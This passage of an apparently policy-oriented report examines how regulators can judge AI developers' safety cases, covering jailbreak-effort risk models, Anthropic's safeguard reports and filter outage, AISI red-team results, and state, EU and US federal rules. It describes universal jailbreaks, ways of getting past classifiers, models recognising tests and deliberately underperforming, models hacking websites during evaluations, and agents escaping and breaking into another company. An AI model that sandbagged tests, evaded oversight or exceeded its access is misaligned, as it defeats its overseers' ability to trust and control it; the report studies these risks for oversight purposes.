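Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, which determines how much time to add.

The next step converts hours into risk. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

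R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The added risk is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all. Only p(t) differs between the two. Safeguards don't stop the novice in this model but make everything take longer. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r of them past the safeguards, then

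p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and a novice who finishes the project has a 10% chance of success. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the novice needs 30 answers and gets one a day, so the project takes 30 days. If the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the project takes 90 days. Without any assistant, it takes 120 days.

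| | Days needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 3% | 0.03 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Protected assistant | 90 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the limit were 0.05 added successes a year, the developer could release the protected assistant. But if 15% of novices were willing to spend 90 days, the assistant would add 0.12 and exceed the limit, even with the same safeguards and red-team results. The verdict can depend on how patient would-be attackers are, which nobody can measure well. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a very helpful assistant might tempt more people to try. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and suggest choosing cautious values where possible.

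### What triggers a response

The red team in the example keeps working after release because far more people are then looking for ways around the safeguards, and some share what they find. It searches social media and black markets as an attacker would, and may buy a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly any harmful request in a subject. If the red team finds an easier method, E(r) falls and the developer recalculates the risk.

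When the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removed all protection. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices needed time to complete their projects, so responding within a month was soon enough. They admit that the one-month deadline is arbitrary and that the method does not suit threats that need only a few answers or a few days.

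A regulator would want more evidence for some parts of this case than for others. The red team's curves are good design evidence, and they are also operating evidence if the red team attacks the live system over a long period. The evidence that the developer will respond within a month is its policy to do so. A record of a drill would be better evidence, and the paper recommends practising. The evidence that safeguards will stay in place is again the developer's policy, plus a judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be willing and able to remove them. This judgement overlooks the company's own staff, who can switch a safeguard off by accident.

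### What Anthropic published in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out.

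Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures and matches them to the policy's criteria. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Other measures protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. For example, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. This list is mostly design evidence, plus the company's word that it has implemented the measures.

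Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is closer to a safety case. It covers the threat, the safeguards, the tests and their limitations, and the remaining ways around the safeguards. Anthropic aimed to put "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm rather than calculate the risk, because it considered confident figures infeasible. This avoids false precision but makes the top claim harder to disprove, since a significant obstacle may still be insufficient.

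The strongest evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones tested and were meant to raise fewer false alarms, so they might have been easier to beat. The challenge therefore provided design evidence about a related control.

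To fill this gap, Anthropic replayed old attacks that had got useful answers out of an early version. A previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack blocked 93.1% of them, and the system it was about to release blocked 98.3%, so the share that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. This is a true before-and-after comparison because both systems faced the same attacks. But real attackers who meet a new filter look for new methods, which the replay doesn't test.

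Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a collection, then tested it on the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. On one set of biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took another one or two hours, though deployment could take days.

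### Eleven months without the filters

In its 2025 report, Anthropic promised to test its safeguards for consistency "across product surfaces". In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

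This is a failure of coverage much like NatWest's, where monitoring software treated cash as cheques. Even a skilled red team could not have found it by attacking the public product. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic thought of a platform for contractors as a product surface. The company did not consider these platforms in its first risk report, published in February 2026, and rated the risk "very low". It has since corrected that rating to "low".

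Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is some evidence about outcomes, which is rare in this field. Its strength depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed, and staff would have to read a random sample of the messages it didn't flag to measure that. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also concluded that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which seems right, since it had assumed in its earlier argument that there were none.

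The Next Web pointed out that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A regulator should not infer from this that the rivals have no such gaps.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

In its risk reports, Anthropic makes arguments about several dangers, including sabotage by its own models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of these arguments with access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, although the risk may still be very low.

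According to its table of contents, the February report also had a section of evidence on how often effective universal jailbreaks were available and how Anthropic had dealt with them. This is the right subject for operating evidence because others could check it against Anthropic's 2025 forecast that such jailbreaks would be publicly available for no more than one day in every five to ten.

Some of Anthropic's other publications show how easily a plan can be mistaken for a changed control. One of its safety goals concerned data retention, which determines how far back a company can search for misuse. Anthropic marked the goal complete after staff wrote an internal report on possible improvements and sent it to the leadership. This was honest because the goal was only to write the report, but no control had changed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by contrast, describes a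 changed control. It says Anthropic has extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its most advanced AI agents. A regulator would still need to know what share "most" represents and which uses remain unmonitored.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) is the closest thing to regular outcome evidence. It describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to an Associated Press story published by WDBO, those responsible ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists, and some users tried to do research that could have led to biological weapons. The cases prove that Anthropic detected some misuse, but like a count of banks' suspicious transaction reports, they can't show whether the harm is rising or falling.

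Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published less that resembles a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* outlines a plan for making safety cases, which would argue either that a model is too weak to be dangerous or that safeguards contain a more capable one. OpenAI's closest documents are its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the 2025 card for its Deep Research product, OpenAI warned that its models were close to its "high" risk threshold. Clymer and colleagues quote this warning as a reason to test safeguards rigorously, but on its own it only acknowledges a risk and isn't evidence that safeguards work. System cards also contain test results, but a reader has to work out which claim each result supports. Both companies, along with Anthropic and Meta, took part in the outside assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February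 to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents that the companies use internally.

The table sorts the main published evidence by the stage it supports.

| Source | Design | Implementation | Operating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 reports, 2025 | Attack trials on earlier classifiers; replayed attacks on the new ones | The company's description of its measures | Little, since the safeguards were new | None |
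| Anthropic, risk report, August 2026 | Arguments about each threat | Disclosure that filters were off for contractors | Eleven months of failure on one platform | Search of past messages, with no clear misuse found |
| Anthropic, threat report, September 2026 | None | None | Misuse that staff detected | Known cases, without a total |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Outline of two types of safety case | None | None | None |

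### Before-and-after tests of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading developers' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. The institute calls this a fortyfold increase in effort.

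Both attacks eventually worked about equally well, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The expert could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but needed a new attack for the later one. Part of the difference therefore comes from fixing a known weakness, an improvement that lasts only until somebody publishes another. The comparison covers only two systems and one type of harm, so it can't establish a trend for the industry.

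Progress elsewhere was weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but only ten minutes to break those against other harmful content. AISI also found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The work developers put into safeguards seemed to matter far more, so a developer can't assume its next model will be safer merely because it is more capable.

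Newer results are mixed. In February 2026, UK AI Security Institute researchers announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, seven hours of expert time is no longer a good measure of how hard the safeguards are to break. In May, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This may mean that safeguards outside biology have improved since 2025, but the tests differed.

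In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much money it would take to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The novice in Clymer's safety case has up to $30,000, so even the best result would not show that such a person couldn't afford an attack, though a novice would probably spend the money less efficiently than FAR.AI's experts.

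### Why attack trials are not random samples

A tester can put an upper limit on the share of closed bank alerts with mistakes by checking a random sample, because the alerts don't change during the review. But attackers change their methods until something works, and others can then copy the successful method, so a rare failure may become common within days.

In an early study, 405 people invited by Anthropic spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a model protected by classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak that extracted answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. The hours were not independent trials, since the same people kept trying related ideas, and a different group might have had better ones. The true success rate could therefore be higher than the limit of about one in 1,000 hours that independent random trials would imply. Four people later succeeded in the public challenge,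 which had different entrants and somewhat different rules.

Their average of 50 hours leaves out everyone who tried and gave up, so it understates the effort a typical attacker should expect. But it overstates the effort needed to copy a finished attack, which is the case Anthropic worries about most.

The usual reply is to make the red team stronger than the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with proven skills, paying them for success and excluding anyone with shares in the developer, because shareholders would lose money if they delayed a release. Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or about $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. It also planned to watch black markets, because a skilled attacker who can sell a jailbreak for more may not report it. These measures make a failed attack more informative, but they don't establish the probability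 that other attacks will fail. A developer can fairly claim that people with certain skills and resources failed in a certain time, but to claim that 99% of attackers will fail, it needs evidence about who the attackers are.

### When the evidence expires

A result describes one model with one set of safeguards against the attacks known at the time. Anthropic listed several changes that would prompt a new assessment, including a new model, a new product and a new form of access, such as letting customers retrain a model. If the company learned of a change that materially weakened its argument, it would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. It would also repeat the whole assessment at least once a year. That is a long interval, since AISI's comparison shows that systems six months apart can differ fortyfold.

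Safeguards also change after release. Fable 5 passes biology requests that could serve good or harmful purposes to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company wants to give professional biologists more direct access. That would help medical research, but earlier tests would no longer describe what those users could do. A change in how a model is used can matter just as much. In October 2026, UK AI Security Institute researchers found that removing dangerous data from the training of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

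An assumption in a safety case can stop being true even when the safeguard hasn't changed. In 2025 Anthropic was reassured by signs that jailbreaks made a model's answers worse. This evidence was imperfect, because people in the jailbreaking challenge moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to seek a better one. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, more recent work at Anthropic has found that this loss of quality has nearly disappeared in newer models. Any safety case that relied on the loss of quality would now need a new argument, even if its classifiers still blocked the same share of attacks.

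A developer can also change the limit. For the most serious biological risks, Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker, and it now asks whether the model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The change may be justified, but a developer that passes the new test may not have reduced the risk described in the old one. A regulator comparing two safety cases should first check that they have the same top claim.

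### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested. UK AI Security Institute researchers found that models can also deliberately perform badly on dangerous tasks when told to, although they had not seen a model do so unprompted. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves with real users.

The problem is smaller for a classifier that runs separately from the model, since it blocks the same text whatever the model believes. It is larger for safeguards that depend on the model's own refusals, and largest for claims about what a model would do without being told to. In their example, Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2025, but developers would have to show that it still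 holds for each new model.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the evidence for that claim comes largely from tests, which a model with covert abilities might recognise as tests. He finds the claim plausible for now but expects it to become less so.

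One response is to search a model's internal activity for signs of deliberate underperformance. AISI has tried programs that do this. They worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Another response is to rely less on tests and more on records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to think it is being examined. This works only if the developer reads the records. Anthropic did not discover three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites during evaluations until it reviewed 141,006 runs, and Zvi noted that it did this review only after the events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether those three incidents were the only ones.

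## What AI rules and safety frameworks require developers to show

Two laws already apply to frontier developers: California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Unlike a letter from a member of Congress, a law can require an AI company to answer. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California and New York laws mostly regulate what a developer writes about its safeguards, while European officials can also ask to test the model. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further than the state laws.

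### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it could probably satisfy the law on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

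The duty to comply is stronger because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. The judge in the NatWest case similarly measured the bank against its own policy on annual reviews. Only California's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

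With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

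SB 53 requires no audit and gives the emergency office no power to inspect a developer's systems, so the state would mostly learn of a broken promise from an incident, a journalist or an employee. The law protects employees who manage these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These provisions may be the most useful part of the law, since TD Bank's staff knew about the unmonitored payments years before the bank acted.

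Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If agents escaped from a test and broke into another company without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was on a catastrophic scale, or if the agents had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

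In March 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed amendments that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. Like SB 53, the New York State Senate's text requires developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and they need the regulator's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than quarterly. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and violations include failing to follow the framework.

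The RAISE Act's regulator is New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Its new AI office can write rules, which California's emergency office largely cannot. Specialists disagree about how the two states' required frameworks compare. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, while Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, consider New York's more detailed. The department could settle this with a rule. It might also ask for operating evidence, such as a log of when each safeguard was running, but it is uncertain how far the courts would let it go beyond the Act's text. Both state laws may also face a federal challenge. An executive order by President Trump directs agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards these two as possible prime targets.

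### The European Union

The AI Act's safety rules cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, if the developer offers them in the EU. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Code of Practice, especially its Safety and Security chapter, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that doesn't sign must still prove by other means that it complies with the Act, and Kodama and Chen note that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

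The chapter requires more evidence than SB 53 does. Signatories must give their evaluators adequate computing power, documents and time (at least 20 business days is recommended). Evaluators should also get a version of the model with few safeguards if the assessment requires it. Independent outside evaluators must test each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Signatories must also name the attackers they intend to protect their model weights from, including their own insiders and the model itself, which might copy its weights elsewhere.

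After a serious incident, signatories report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An intrusion by escaped agents could therefore be reportable even if it injured nobody. Signatories send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, they must submit a final report with a root cause analysis and the corrective measures "taken or recommended". American examiners similarly record the cause of a bank's deficiency and the corrective action. Because a recommended measure is only a plan, the office would have to ask later whether the developer had carried it out.

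Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. In the worst case, it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Office could use these powers to require a developer to state what share of its traffic a filter covers, then test that figure by sending requests through every product.

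It is unclear whether the office will do so. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. It had already held such talks for a year before August. The approach suits a new regulator that is still learning how the models work, but because the talks are private, the public cannot tell whether a developer produced test records or only offered reassurances.

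The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the duties on general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER bill

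In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, staff with enough authority to prevent unwanted hacking, outside audits and a review by an independent board committee. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they came with no enforcement mechanism, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

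The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and carry no penalties, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

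A company could therefore meet all five commitments before an auditor had tested any safeguards. The January standards come closest to evidence of implementation, but a standard can be "in place" as a document before engineers have built the control it describes. Breaking the accord is not itself illegal, but a developer that falsely claimed to have kept it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

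The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require much more. The text of 22 July 2026 still had a blank for the bill number. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that Trump still opposed federal legislation, so the bill shows what lawmakers are considering but gives no regulator any power yet.

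Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their internal controls and report whether they had substantially complied with their frameworks. The very largest would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate and recommend fixes. The developer would have 14 days to reply, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the reply.

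That opinion would cover repairs that the developer has made or "intends to take", so a promise could be enough at this stage. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the Commerce Department order a further assessment of whether the developer made the repairs, which would be close to validation by a bank examiner. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if it injured no one. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day in penalties, so one that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if the court counted it as a single violation.

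The table sorts the requirements by the kind of evidence they produce.

| Instrument | Acknowledgement and design | Implementation | Operation | Outcome | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Published framework; summaries of risk assessments | Duty to follow the framework, without routine proof | None required | Serious incidents, within 15 days | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
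| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, unless the regulator adds rules | None required, unless the regulator adds rules | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Rules by the financial regulator; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework; internal and outside evaluations | Documents and model access on request | Records on request; follow-up reports after incidents | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; orders to repair, restrict or recall |
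| White House accord | Roadmap by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Audit without a finishing date | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill only) | Framework; six-monthly judgement on whether safeguards are adequate | Annual audit of compliance | Annual audit; possible checks on repairs | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension of a model |

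The outcome column contains only incident reports, which cannot show whether harm is becoming more or less common.

### What developers have put in their frameworks

Much of this law depends on what developers have written in their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm commitments ("we will") than for tentative ones ("we may consider").

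Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger commitments were evidently possible.

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. American bank supervisors now rely on a bank's own auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, but most AI developers have not documented an internal audit function that a regulator could use in the same way. Outside reviews were more common but often narrow. Anthropic committed to a review roughly every year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". No framework contained real proof that its safeguards against misuse were strong enough for the company's own thresholds, and the best score on that criterion was 25%.

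Stelling's team also found that discretionary wording, such as that in NatWest's policy on monitoring, "limits what regulators can verify". Google DeepMind moved towards such wording between two versions of its framework. In the earlier version, it promised that safety cases "will be updated" through attack trials and new threat models. In the later version, it wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

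These scores measure documents, so a developer that writes well and does little would outscore one with good controls and a brief framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that the company controls a third of its risks.

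The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected material on nine companies under 37 indicators, including test results, incidents and whistleblowing policies as well as frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the five companies that appear in both studies.

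| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | Score for internal audit, 2025 | Index grade for framework, 2026 | Overall index grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | D | F |

OpenAI and xAI had fallen since the previous edition, and Meta had risen. The two studies agree on the order of the top two and put xAI last, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than independent studies would provide, because the institute took its framework indicators and much of the evidence from SaferAI.

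A more basic limit of the index is that the institute could not verify what companies told it and assumed that official reports were truthful. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not return its survey. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but endorsing a policy position is not evidence about a company's controls. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator could use the grades to decide where to look first, but a C+ doesn't establish that a company switched on a particular filter.

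### Three tests of whether a commitment binds

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated SB 53. It said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) for any model at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

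OpenAI set out this reading in the system card it published with the model, so it explained the rule at the same time as it announced that it had passed. Its reading may well be what the drafters intended. Stelling and colleagues had found that the framework listed "potential safeguards" for High capability without explicitly committing to them, and that OpenAI's leadership could accept the remaining risk. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so sincerity alone would not have been a defence. But a court would first have to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous sentence required. An auditor would want to see a record that OpenAI had adopted the narrower reading before it knew how the model had scored.

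xAI's framework of August 2025 has the opposite problem, since its limit on dishonesty is perfectly clear. The company would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. The rate that xAI reported for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 was higher than the one for Grok 4 and still just under the limit. xAI thus kept its commitment while its model became less honest on the chosen measure. A regulator that checked only for compliance would have recorded a pass both times.

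xAI had also weakened other parts of the framework before finalizing it. A draft from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to let outsiders attack the safeguards. The final version dropped the thresholds, and under it xAI "may" give outside testers certain material. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. It released the model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure tied a breach to a release decision. xAI did not return the survey, so the index contains no reply from the company.

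Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Stelling's team contrasted this extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes elsewhere. The institute's reviewers were harsher and complained of a "moving goalpost" at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

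Anthropic's earlier promise to pause training was less firm than it sounded, because the previous version of its policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if competitors had no equivalent ones and its own contribution to the risk would be small. A promise to pause shows only what a company intends to do, and removing it did not switch off any filter. But outsiders lost a clear test, which was whether Anthropic stopped training when its safeguards fell short. They now have to judge the arguments in its risk reports, one of which METR found inadequately supported.

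SB 53 would not have prevented the revision. A developer that materially changes the framework the law requires must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. In December 2025, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law, which Stelling's team considered less comprehensive than the company's scaling policy. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a document that the Attorney General may find harder to enforce.

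### Is disclosure enough?

Lawmakers had reasons to start with disclosure. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, and a law that required a particular filter could be out of date within months. Bank examiners similarly tell a bank what it must fix but not how. Rigid commitments can also distort a risk assessment if staff know an honest answer would stop a product. Published frameworks at least give outsiders something to compare. Stelling's team could identify xAI's retreat only because both versions of its framework were public.

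But the immaturity of the science explains only part of what is missing. A combination of the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that the methods may not exist yet. The same combination would have scored 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. Developers could appoint internal auditors and risk officers, as banks and airlines have done for decades, without any scientific breakthrough.

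The Californian penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less and use vaguer wording. Suppose one company promises to test its safeguards every quarter and misses a quarter, while another promises to test them when appropriate and tests nothing all year. The first could owe up to $1 million, and the second would probably owe nothing. Bad publicity works against this incentive, since customers or staff may care about a grade of F, but xAI's decline in the index suggests that it does not influence every company.

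A law can let developers choose their safeguards and still specify what evidence they must provide. It could, for example, require a developer to report what share of its traffic each filter covered, when the filter was off, and who approved every change. These figures would have revealed Anthropic's eleven-month gap if the company had included its contractors' platforms, and reporting them doesn't require agreement on which filter is best. The EU's AI Office can already ask for them. New York's regulator might be able to from January, while California's emergency office would depend on the developer having promised them in its framework.

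Auditors under the FRONTIER bill would still measure the developer against its own framework, so the annual audit alone would not solve this problem. The bill's licensed verifiers would judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and a developer could not avoid that judgment by rewriting its framework. But the bill defines safeguards as adequate if they reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. No one can calculate that balance with any confidence, so two competent verifiers could examine the same safeguards and reach opposite conclusions.

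## Who checks the evidence and what they are allowed to see

Two verifiers may disagree about a developer's safeguards because one read the system logs and the other read a summary the developer prepared. Before relying on a check, a regulator needs to know who did it, who paid for it and which records the checker could open.

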